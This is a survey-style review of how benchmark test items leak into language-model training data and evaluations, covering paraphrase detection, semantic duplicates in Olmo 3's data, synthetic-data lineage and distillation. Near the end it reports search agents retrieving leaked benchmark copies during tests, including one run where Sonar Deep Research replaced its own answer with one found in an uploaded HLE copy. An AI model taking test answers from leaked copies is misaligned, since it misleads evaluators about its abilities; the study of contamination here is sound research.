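Developers search for word overlap because it takes little computation. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, argues that a definition of what is in the training data should fit its purpose, and that definitions based on word overlap often don't. In one experiment, a fine-tuned model completed a text word for word although its fine-tuning examples shared no run of tokens with that text. The researchers constructed those examples to produce this result, but ordinary paraphrases can also teach a model an answer without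 any overlap.

### Reworded benchmarks in 2023

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, used a language model to reword the questions of three benchmarks and then fine-tuned models on the reworded questions. Llama 2 13B's score rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on the original MMLU questions and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. Training on a Chinese translation of MMLU raised its MMLU score to 80.9%. The HumanEval score of CodeLlama 13B, a related coding model, rose from 36.0% to 81.1% after training on reworded Python, but only to 48.2% after training on versions in C.

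The models' exposure was extreme; for MMLU, they trained on the reworded test 16 times. The results show that training on a paraphrase can raise a score nearly as much as training on the original question, but they don't show how much paraphrases in ordinary training data raise scores.

The researchers also tested ways of detecting the copies on sets of pairs, half of them rewordings and half random. A search for 10-word overlaps inevitably found none of the rewordings or translations, because the researchers had kept only rewordings that this kind of search missed. Embedding search, which uses a model to turn each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions, did better. One embedding model found nearly all the English rewordings of algebra and sociology questions but almost none of the Chinese translations. A multilingual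 model found the translations but missed most of the reworded history questions.

Yang and colleagues therefore used embedding search to find the training texts closest to each test item, then used GPT-4 to check whether any of them was the same problem. They found reworded versions of 31 of the 164 HumanEval problems in a sample of The Stack, a collection of public code, and of 14 in a sample of RedPajama.

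They also found rephrased versions of 21 HumanEval problems, 12.8% of the benchmark, in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. In one pair, both tasks are to write a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. The developers of Phi-1, a small coding model, had noticed similar duplicates in their own generated data. This can happen without anyone copying HumanEval, because a model that writes thousands of beginner exercises will eventually write some that are already in a test.

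A dataset's training portion can also contain reworded copies of its test problems. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 79 of MATH's 5,000 test problems in its training set. For example, one test problem asks for the number of three-digit multiples of 11, and a training problem asks how many three-digit numbers are divisible by 11. The K2 Team started from about 250 million mathematics problems and used only training portions where it could, which excludes the test files but not any reworded copies in the training portions.

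Even a search for exact copies has to cover more than one language when the data is translated. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used a 13-gram check in both languages because its training corpus paired translated questions with their English originals. The paper acknowledges that this check cannot find paraphrases and that no further check was done.

### Searching for similar words

*SoftMatcha 2* extends exact search by accepting words with similar meanings, as well as a few added or missing words. Like embedding search, it uses vectors, but for single words rather than whole texts, and the words must stay in order. To search for "olympics gold medal", the software:

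1. Lists the words similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus.
2. Extends each of these with words similar to "gold" and keeps the phrases that occur in the corpus.
3. Does the same with words similar to "medal".

The check at each step keeps the list of possible phrases short, because most combinations never occur in real text. Without it, the number of phrases would multiply with every word. In tests on 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.3 seconds.

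If cᵢ is the cosine similarity between the i-th word of the query and the word in its place, the similarity of two phrases of equal length is

1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1)), with β = 10,000

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and equals 1 when the directions are the same. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the word similarities are 0.63 and 0.85, and the formula gives 0.62. The result is always close to the lowest word similarity, so one unrelated word is enough to rule out a match. Each added or missing word also lowers the result, though a word like "the" makes little difference.

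The researchers searched FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, for leaked questions from seven benchmarks. They divided 2,564 benchmark items into overlapping 10-token pieces and flagged an item if at least 80% of its pieces had a match with a similarity of 0.6 or more. This soft search added 36 items to the 338 that exact search had flagged. The researchers read all 36 and judged 29 to be real leaks. Of these, 18 were the same question in slightly different words, and 11 used the same template with different numbers.

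Even the figure of 29 may be too high. The researchers counted "What is 123 / 8?" as leaked because a page works through 163/4, yet they rejected a match between two questions about greatest common divisors that also differed only in their numbers. They also counted a question that mentions an American law on archaeological remains as leaked because a page mentions the same law, although the page doesn't ask the question.

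Many of the real matches differ from the test item by only a comma or a word. The software compares single words, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States", and it would not match the ferry problem with the one about Mia's reading. Its extra matches are therefore mostly near-exact copies, and they are little help in estimating how many paraphrases a corpus contains.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

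Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for texts with the same content as test items. They count a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Duplicates can therefore be more general problems, or problems with a different story but the same algorithm. They call training on these duplicates soft contamination.

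They embedded a 1% sample of the pre-training data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text, and compared every text with every item in four benchmarks. They examined two of the benchmarks in detail: MBPP, a set of short Python tasks for beginners, and a set of 468 problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. For each item, they took up to 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of five training datasets. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each candidate was a duplicate of the item, and Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the ones Flash had accepted.

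The search found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP task. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one.

Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge against about 190 hand-labelled pairs. It accepted at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. When the test problem was a special case of the training problem, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. They conclude that their figures are lower bounds, because the judge missed some duplicates and because they searched so little of the pre-training data.

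That conclusion is safer for MBPP than for CodeForces. An item counts as duplicated if the judges accept any one of up to 500 candidates, so even rare mistakes add up. The study confirmed 1,150 CodeForces pairs, about 2.5 per problem. A first judge that wrongly accepted one candidate in 200 could alone have produced that many, so the 75.9% figure depends heavily on how well the second judge removed such mistakes. For MBPP, about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates, far more than errors at the measured rate could explain.

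A language model also sorted the confirmed CodeForces pairs and a sample of the MBPP pairs by type. The table gives percentages.

| How the training text differs from the item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word the same | 15.3 | 2.2 |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9 | 19.3 |
| Different programming language | 0.3 | 7.9 |
| Different human language | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Opposite version of the problem | 1.6 | 4.1 |
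| More general problem | 8.0 | 22.6 |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2 | 42.9 |

How serious this is depends on whether the last two rows count as contamination. One MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate asks for the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, and a standard textbook method solves both. A model that makes this connection has arguably learned to program, while training on a near-verbatim copy of a CodeForces problem gives a more obvious advantage.

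Some duplicates contain no usable answer. One CodeForces problem has strings of up to 200,000 letters, but the program in the matching training text tries every possible substring, which would take far too long.

### Duplicates that published filters missed

Spiesberger and colleagues ran published decontamination methods on the confirmed pairs to see how many the methods would have removed. The last row also includes several tools for comparing code or finding near-identical documents.

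| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5's full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram overlap | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

This failure is partly due to the choice of pairs, which had already passed at least one round of filtering when the Olmo team cleaned the data. The same methods would probably remove a larger share of such pairs from raw data. The methods also cannot be expected to find a different problem that needs the same algorithm, and a developer might not want to delete that problem.

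But the methods missed even some obvious copies. Together they removed about 125 of the 1,150 CodeForces pairs, although about 176 pairs were almost word for word the same. Of nine model reports the researchers reviewed, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, only the Gemini 2.5 report mentioned a semantic method, and it gave no details.

### Training on copies of half a benchmark

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model on copies of one half and tested it on the original items from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers for the training examples.

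The three benchmarks were ZebraLogic, MBPP and the murder-mystery part of MuSR. The MuSR part has 250 long stories, and in each one the model has to choose between two suspects. MuSR's makers generated each story from a diagram of its clues, so the researchers could write a new story from the same diagram. ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles about matching people with, for instance, houses and pets. For each benchmark, the researchers also tested the model on a control, a different benchmark from a similar field.

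| Benchmark | Training copies | Before | Copied half | Other half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR | New story, same clues | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 → 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrased | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Reordered, new categories, paraphrased | 36.9 | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.1 → 50.4 |
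| MBPP | Exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP | Different Python solutions | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves of MuSR, whether the model trained on exact copies or new stories. The researchers call this shallow generalization, meaning that training on copies of some items improves results on the rest of the benchmark but not on related benchmarks.

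The other two benchmarks didn't follow the same pattern. Training on exact copies of ZebraLogic puzzles raised scores on both halves, but paraphrases had little effect, and the most heavily altered copies lowered the score by more than 8 points. The researchers suspect that combining several changes made the training puzzles too different from the test puzzles. The model had also already been trained on many of the puzzles, because Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of them. The Olmo team has since corrected this error.

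On MBPP, exact copies raised scores mainly on the copied tasks. Different solutions to the same tasks raised scores on both the copied and uncopied halves, but the 7.2-point gain on the uncopied half is only about 1.5 standard errors.

### Weak control benchmarks

The claim that the gains were shallow depends on the controls, and two of the three were poor. For MuSR, the control was TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28.3%, compared with about 24% for guessing. A model that scores this close to chance may not improve on the test even if its reasoning has become somewhat better. For ZebraLogic, the control was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions rather than logic puzzles.

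HumanEval matched MBPP much better because both test short Python functions and the model scored well above zero on it. It was also the only control that improved after training on different solutions to MBPP tasks. The gain of 11.7 points suggests a more general improvement in programming, though it is only a little over two standard errors and could be partly luck. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and recommend choosing a control on which the model already scores well above chance.

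They also fine-tuned the model on the non-duplicate training texts closest to each benchmark. This barely changed the MuSR and MBPP scores and lowered ZebraLogic's to 22.9%, so they conclude that topic similarity doesn't explain the gains. But the closest texts for MuSR had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and the researchers found none that resembled a MuSR problem. A fairer comparison would be to train the model on new murder mysteries based on new sets of clues. If that also raised accuracy by 20 points, the gain would come from learning how to do this type of puzzle, not from copying particular items.

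### Duplicates at the estimated natural rate

In the MuSR experiment, the model trained only on MuSR copies, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran a second experiment with a more realistic mixture. About 40% of the 0.1% of training texts most similar to a given MBPP task were duplicates of it, which suggests a rate of 4 duplicates in 10,000 texts (0.4 × 0.001). They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with new versions of 125 MuSR stories, using four versions of each story to give the same rate. Another run used four exact copies of each story instead, and a clean run used none.

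The table shows accuracy on the 125 stories that the models had not trained on in any version.

| Model | Passes through the data | Clean | New versions | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 5 | 57.4 | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 10 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5 | 56.4 | 69.0 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

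After ten passes, new versions had raised accuracy on the other stories by 10 to 11 points in all three models. Olmo 3 had no gain after five passes, and more than half of its later gap came from a fall in the clean model's score.

The rate is less natural than it sounds because it comes from MBPP, whose tasks are so simple that many programs contain them. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Copying 125 stories at once also made murder mysteries 5% of the training set. Since the gain spread to uncopied stories, the total amount of murder mystery text probably matters more than the number of copies of any one story. Before this training, the base models scored between 50% and 55% on these stories, where guessing gives 50%, so they had a lot to learn about this type of puzzle.

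### Gains on items that nobody copied

Labeling items individually is based on the assumption that exposure to an item affects only the score on that item. If training on copies of some items also raises the score on the rest, even perfect labels will miss part of the effect.

If an evaluator knew exactly which half of each benchmark the fine-tuned models had trained on, they could calculate the estimated performance gain (EPG) from the previous section, which is the full score minus the score on unflagged items. They could then compare the EPG with the actual gain, because the score before fine-tuning is known.

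| Training copies | Full score | Score on unflagged half | EPG | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | 87.6 | 87.3 | 0.3 | 21.6 |
| MuSR, new story | 86.0 | 86.2 | −0.2 | 20.0 |
| MBPP, exact | 55.9 | 48.8 | 7.1 | 9.5 |

With correct labels, contamination would appear to have made no difference on MuSR, although the score had risen by more than 20 points. On MBPP, about three-quarters of the gain from exact copies would be visible.

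The label "clean" would be correct for an uncopied MuSR story, since the corpus contains no copy of it, but copies of other stories could still have affected the model's answer. The fine-tuned model would probably do well on more stories from the same generator, so its score is a fair measure of that narrow skill, though it may not be a fair measure of reasoning about evidence in general.

Paraphrases in the training data also weaken Xiao and Cheng's comparison of original and reworded questions, because gains can carry over to new wording, as they did in LeakScale.

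### Similarity scores and template families

One possible fix is to add a nearest-neighbour score to each item record, giving the similarity of the closest text in a named corpus. This is more informative than a yes-or-no label from exact search, but it is hard to interpret. In Olmo 3's data, almost no candidates with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, while 60% to 85% of those above 0.8 were. Many items would score between these two values.

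The best threshold also varies by subject. Yang and colleagues found that a cutoff of 0.8 could work for abstract algebra but would miss reworded sociology questions, while a cutoff of 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions. The closest text is also often not the duplicate. It was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, whereas judges who could look at 100 candidates found a duplicate for 75.9%.

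He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, tested similarity thresholds against human judgement in a related task. They had models write fact-checks of news claims from memory and measured how similar the evidence was to that in professional fact-checks. The best threshold, 0.6, agreed with human labels on 75.6% of 180 claims with one embedding model and 82.2% with another. They chose the threshold using those same claims, so agreement on new ones would probably be lower. They report that 17% to 29% of claims published after the models' cutoffs were potentially contaminated, but these figures are very uncertain because the threshold mislabels about a fifth of claims.

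A trained classifier could replace the threshold. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned one for CodeForces on their judge's labels, and it found 83.6% of the duplicates in a test set while wrongly flagging 3 of 384 other pairs. Duplicates made up a quarter of that test set, but they are probably much rarer in a real corpus. If only 1 pair in 1,000 were a duplicate, the same error rates would produce about nine false alarms for every correct flag, so a person or a stronger model would still have to check the flagged pairs.

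Neither repair deals with gains on uncopied items. To flag those items, a record could include a template-family identifier shared by all items with the same structure, such as the ferry problem and versions of it with other numbers. If an evaluator found one member in the training data, the whole family would get a warning. Benchmark makers who generate items with software could add the identifier automatically.

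It is difficult to decide how broad a family should be. All the MuSR murder mysteries come from one generator, and since the gain spread to all of them, they should probably form a single family. Every item would then have the same identifier, so it could not separate clean items from leaked ones. A family covering all of MBPP would be too broad for exact copies, which added 16.6 points on the copied tasks and only 2.4 on the others. For contest problems, people would also have to decide which algorithms count as the same.

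When the effect spreads across a whole benchmark, a label for the benchmark may be more accurate than labels for its items. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes CoDeC, a benchmark-level score that also responds to training on related material. Datasets that a model had trained on scored near 100%, while some that only resembled its training data reached 60%. A middling score could therefore come from paraphrases of the test or from ordinary texts of the same type, and an evaluator would need access to the training data to find out which.

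## Synthetic training data

Synthetic training data is text that a language model has written or rewritten for training other models. It already makes up a large part of the K2 Team's pre-training corpus. Rewriting can reword a test item and remove its source, date and canary string before another model trains on it.

### How developers make synthetic data

Some developers have a model rewrite web pages to make training data. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* and released FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. They gave web pages to SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, with four separate instructions, so one page can produce four training texts. The instructions were to turn the page into a tutorial, a list of frequently asked questions, a table followed by a question and answer,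 or a mathematical word problem with a worked solution.

Other developers have a model write new problems. For *CHIMERA*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 divide subjects such as mathematics and chemistry into topics, then write problems and answers for each. They kept a problem only if both GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, judged it valid, which left 9,225 problems on 1,179 topics. Some developers instead give the model existing problems and ask it for similar ones.

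In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model, which is usually stronger. The student can train on text the teacher has written, or learn to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. Zhu and colleagues used text written by Qwen3-235B, an open model. It wrote a long solution to each problem, and another model checked the solution's final answer against GPT-5's. Solutions with the right answer became examples for supervised fine-tuning. Some of the problems the teacher got wrong were still useful for reinforcement learning, which needs only the final answer.

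### Where a test item can enter

The seed text, the page or problem that the generator starts from, may already contain a test item. Under FinePhrase's word-problem instruction, the generator writes a problem based on the numbers in the page. If the page contains a test problem, the generator may well produce the same problem in other words.

The item can also come from the generator's own training data. GPT-5 received only a topic when it wrote each CHIMERA problem, but it could have reproduced one it had memorized. Yang and colleagues found reworded HumanEval tasks in model-written exercises, so generators do produce such duplicates, whether from memory or by coincidence.

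Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) tested a related effect in *SYNBENCH*, a study of models that write artificial versions of confidential documents. One of their datasets, HoC, consists of short texts from cancer research, about half of which are in the public training corpus of the open model OLMo 2. The researchers made versions of HoC with increasing shares of texts from that corpus, had OLMo 2 write synthetic data from each version, and trained classifiers on the synthetic data. As the share rose, the classifiers did better on real texts, by up to 3.4%.

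So a generator's earlier exposure can benefit a second model that trains only on its output. However, the gain was in classifying texts, not answering benchmark questions. Sun and colleagues call the experiment fully controlled, but the versions contained different texts, and the online texts may simply be easier to imitate. They also found that synthetic data was more realistic for datasets with more text online (rank correlation 0.76), though they acknowledge that other differences between the datasets could explain this.

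Benchmark scores can also influence training data when no benchmark item enters it. Niklaus and colleagues chose their instructions, generator and mixture of pages by training small models and comparing their average scores on 12 benchmarks. They then reported FinePhrase's results on the same 12. A developer who picks the best of 16 recipes this way passes on at most four bits of information from the benchmarks, equivalent to the answers to two four-option questions. That is far too little to reveal a test's answers, but the choice can favour data in the same format as the test. Niklaus and colleagues distinguish better data from "benchmark-format alignment". Their table format, which ends with a question and answer, raised the score on the reading test SQuAD v2 by 18.72 points over ordinary web pages but lowered HellaSwag from 9.25 to 7.66.

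### From a forum post to a student's training data

Suppose the invented ferry problem was written in March 2025 for a benchmark whose files carry a canary string. In May, the pupil from the earlier example posts it on a homework forum and asks whether the answer is 63. A crawler saves the page in June. In January 2026, a developer has a model turn the page into a word problem:

> A boat takes 36 vehicles across a lake in the morning. In the afternoon it takes 9 fewer. Find the day's total. Solution: 36 − 9 = 27, and 36 + 27 = 63.

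In April, a second developer takes this problem from the first developer's dataset and has a teacher model write a more detailed solution. The solution gives 63 as its final answer, so the developer keeps it and trains a student model on it.

| Stage | Source | Date | Web address | Canary string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark file | Names the benchmark | March 2025 | Download page | Present |
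| Forum post | Doesn't name the benchmark | May 2025 | Forum page | Lost, because the pupil copied only the question |
| Crawler's copy | Names only the forum | Adds the crawl date, June 2025 | Kept | Absent |
| Rewritten problem | Lost unless the developer stores it | January 2026; earlier dates lost unless stored | Lost unless stored | Absent |
| Student's training example | Names the first developer's dataset at best | April 2026; earlier dates lost unless stored | Lost unless both developers store it | Absent |

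The final example may carry no date earlier than April 2026, although the problem is more than a year older. To connect the two, the developers would need a lineage record, which lists the texts and models that a training example came from. For this example, it would have to contain:

- an identifier and content hash for the forum page and the rewritten problem
- the page's address, posting date and crawl date
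- the name, version and training cutoff of the generator and the teacher, with the date and prompt of each run
- any canary string or benchmark match found in an earlier version
- the result of any check on the answer
- the benchmarks whose scores helped the developers choose the pipeline

A page's canary-string label has to carry over automatically to every text generated from that page, because rewriting tends to remove the string. Answers also need to be checked, because generators make mistakes. In a sample of 10,000 word problems written by SmolLM2, only 57.3% of the equations were correct. A rewritten test item may therefore teach a wrong answer until a later developer has a teacher model solve it again.

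With this record, a developer could search the forum page instead of the rewritten problem. An ordinary 13-word search would find the item there, and the developer could delete everything made from the page.

Niklaus and colleagues provide part of such a record for the sample texts in their paper by naming the Common Crawl file each page came from. One file name includes the date 16 May 2013. But a single file holds thousands of pages, so a reader would still have to search it for the right page.

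A problem written from the generator's memory has no source page to record. The CHIMERA pipeline stores each problem's subject, topic, question, answer and solution, and whether the solution was correct. A lineage record could add the version and training cutoff of the generator, GPT-5, which would at least rule out benchmarks released after that model as sources.

### What searches for word overlap found

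The rewritten ferry problem and the original share at most two consecutive words ("9 fewer"), so none of the searches described below would match them. A pipeline designed to change the wording will produce few matches even if its source pages are full of test items, so a low match count is weak evidence that the data is clean.

Niklaus and colleagues flagged every document that shared a 10-gram with any item in their 12 benchmarks. The worst configuration was tutorials written by Llama 3.2, where the search flagged 5,991 of 10,546,863 documents, or 0.057%. Across the four formats, it flagged an average of 735 documents per billion tokens, compared with 841 in the source pages. They conclude that rewriting did not increase contamination.

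That conclusion depends on the generator. The rate ranged from 633 with Falcon 3 to 858 with Llama 3.2, slightly above the rate for the source pages. REWIRE, an older rewritten dataset, had about 1,900. NVIDIA's check of its post-training data showed that a small share of flagged documents doesn't mean that few test items leaked.

The pattern of scores is better evidence that copied text did not produce FinePhrase's gains. More than 80% of the matches involved MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of MMLU), HellaSwag or WikiTableQuestions. But the table format's large gain was on SQuAD v2, and its HellaSwag score fell.

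Zhu and colleagues compared the CHIMERA problems with GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a difficult test covering many subjects. Their overlap score is

Scoreₙ = (1/|T|) Σ max |Gₙ(t) ∩ Gₙ(s)| / |Gₙ(t) ∪ Gₙ(s)|

where T is the set of generated problems and Gₙ(x) is the set of distinct n-grams in a text x. For each generated problem t, the formula finds the test question s with the greatest overlap, measured as the n-grams the two share divided by all the n-grams in either. It then averages the results over all the generated problems.

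For GPQA-Diamond, the score was 0 with both 8-grams and 13-grams. For HLE, it was 0 with 13-grams and 7.89 × 10⁻⁶ with 8-grams. Multiplying the 8-gram score by the 9,225 problems gives about 0.07, the result expected from a single pair of questions with 7% overlap. One exact copy would have made the score about 14 times higher. The search therefore rules out word-for-word copies of questions from these two tests, but it doesn't cover reworded questions or the five mathematics competitions also used in the paper.

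The dates of those competitions are more useful for ruling out leakage. After training on CHIMERA, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 9.7 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 18.9) on the November 2025 round of HMMT, a competition for school students. The versions of GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B that made the data date from August and July 2025, so neither could have trained on those problems, and leakage is very unlikely to explain the gain.

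Leakage could still explain part of the 4.3-point gain on GPQA-Diamond, which has been public since 2023. Zhu and colleagues also trained the student on an equal number of problems from another dataset, with solutions by the same teacher, and its GPQA-Diamond score rose by 1.3 points. CHIMERA's extra 3 points may be due to GPT-5 writing better problems, or to some of those problems resembling GPQA questions it had memorized. The overlap score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

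### A measured effect on spoken questions

In *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*, Udandarao, Lu and colleagues (2025) also estimated how much leaked items raised scores. They were training a model to answer spoken questions and made two synthetic datasets for it, Krist and Quest. For Krist, GPT-4o-mini lightly rewrote web pages. For Quest, software collected questions from web pages and GPT-4o answered them. A speech program then read the texts aloud.

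The researchers searched the text behind the audio for overlaps with three tests, using n-grams of every length from 6 to 13. Short n-grams produce many false matches, which the researchers deliberately kept in the count. The search flagged 0.4% of the items in Spoken-Web-Questions, 2.5% in Spoken-TriviaQA and 7.7% in Spoken-LLaMA-Questions. Nearly all the matches were in Krist.

To estimate the effect of the flagged items, Udandarao and colleagues removed them and recalculated each model's accuracy. They compared this with the average accuracy over 100 random removals of the same number of items. The flagged items had no clear effect on the first two tests. On Spoken-LLaMA-Questions, they raised the scores of models trained on Krist by 1.4 to 2.1 points, and almost none of the differences were statistically significant at the 1% level. The largest improvement on that test, 19 points, came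 from adding Quest, which had almost no matches. The researchers reasonably conclude that copied test items were not the main reason synthetic data helped.

The effect on the total was small partly because the search flagged only 23 of the 300 items. For those items to raise the total by 2.1 points, accuracy on them must have been about 27 points higher than on the rest. This gap may be due to exposure, or the flagged questions may be about better-known facts. If the search missed reworded copies, the estimate would be too low.

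### Teachers that trained on the test

A student model can score higher on a test because its teacher trained on the questions, even when the teacher's output is unrelated to the test. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) trained teachers on test questions and then used them to train students on other datasets. The students did better than chance on the original tests without having trained on any of the questions. They warn that researchers could do this by accident if they don't know what their teacher model trained on.

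In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained student models on material with no apparent connection to the test. They fine-tuned teacher models on GPQA's main set, which includes the GPQA-Diamond questions, then trained the students only on the teachers' output, which was either number sequences or answers to general instructions. They also fine-tuned teachers on the training questions of ARC-Challenge, but not on its test questions.

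For the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, the experiment was repeated with a teacher that had not been fine-tuned on the benchmark. The table shows the student's accuracy in percent.

| Test | Teacher's output | Before training | Ordinary teacher | Fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Numbers | 26.26 | 28.28 | 29.80 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answers to instructions | 26.26 | 26.26 | 31.31 |
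| ARC-Challenge | Numbers | 50.00 | 47.44 | 56.31 |
| ARC-Challenge | Answers to instructions | 50.00 | 49.23 | 57.25 |

The GPQA results are weak evidence that test answers passed to the student. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, and the fine-tuned teacher's student answered just three more correctly than the ordinary teacher's student when trained on number sequences, and ten more when trained on written answers. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so even the larger difference could be luck. Training on number sequences raised the GPQA scores of all four students by 2 to 4 points, but only one of them was compared with a student of an ordinary teacher.

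The ARC-Challenge differences of 8 to 9 points are much harder to attribute to chance, because that test has more than 1,000 questions. The teacher had not trained on those questions, so the student must have gained something more general, such as knowledge of school science or practice with the format. Mansurov and colleagues therefore call this transfer of task knowledge, not contamination. Both Gemma students' scores changed by less than a point, so the transfer didn't occur in every model.

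If a teacher model can pass test answers to a student model through number sequences, searching the student's training data for benchmark text will not find them. The lineage record would have to list the teacher and the benchmarks it trained on, and the student's developer may be unable to identify those benchmarks.

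## Leakage during evaluation and who must report it

A benchmark's maker can fill in every field of an item record on the day of release, but an agent that can search the web or open files may look up the answer during a test months later.

### Searching the web during a test

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), GPQA and SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions). They logged every page the agents retrieved and flagged a question if a page's address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. The table gives the percentage of questions flagged.

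| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36 | 1.20 | 2.34 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44 | 1.11 | 1.90 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36 | 0.99 | 4.15 |

HLE and GPQA restrict access to their official files on Hugging Face, but other users had uploaded open copies, some with the canary strings removed. In one run, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer to an HLE question, found a different answer in one of these copies, and gave that answer instead.

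The check is crude because it misses copies on other websites and, for HLE, searches only for the letters "hle", which also occur in words like "athlete".

On HLE, Sonar Pro scored more than 10 points higher on the flagged questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher. The flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 points. This is better evidence than the first comparison because it uses the same questions with and without the block. On GPQA, accuracy had been no higher on the flagged questions, yet blocking the site still lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on them.

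The effect on the whole benchmark is small. If accuracy falls by 15 points on 3.4% of the questions, the HLE score falls by about half a point, which matters only when two models are nearly tied. But blocking one site doesn't remove every leak. When the researchers limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with an unrestricted search. Copies of the questions posted after release may explain some of that drop, but newer pages can also contain legitimate information, and the date filter relied on incomplete data about when pages appeared.

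In the same study, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. The same item can therefore leak to one agent but not to another on the same day.

### Finding a page and using its answer

A page with a benchmark's name in its address may not contain the answer. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of leakage. At the lowest, the search results include a site that often hosts benchmark or exam questions. At the next, the agent opens a page with the question or its specific context but no answer. At the highest, the page contains the question and the answer. They used six sets of medical questions and worked mainly with Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose steps they could read in full.

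The agent opened a page with both the question and the answer for 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, one of the older sets, and for 1% to 8% in each of the other five sets. Judging by the paper's figures, it got about 95% of those MedMCQA questions right, compared with about 85% of the rest. A suspicious web address in the search results was a much less reliable sign that the agent had an advantage. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, the agent scored 88.0% when such an address appeared and 92.8% when none did.

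Wang and colleagues report that leakage inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 biomedical questions from HLE. That figure appears to be the difference between the agent's full score (24.8%) and its score on questions for which no suspicious address appeared (20.8%). The agent opened a page with both the question and the answer for only three of the 149, so leakage could have added at most about 2 points, unless the detection software missed other leaks.

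A high leakage rate can also have little effect on the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Valyu, a commercial agent that appears to rely on curated sources such as the medical index PubMed, visited no such pages for the same questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from papers in PubMed.

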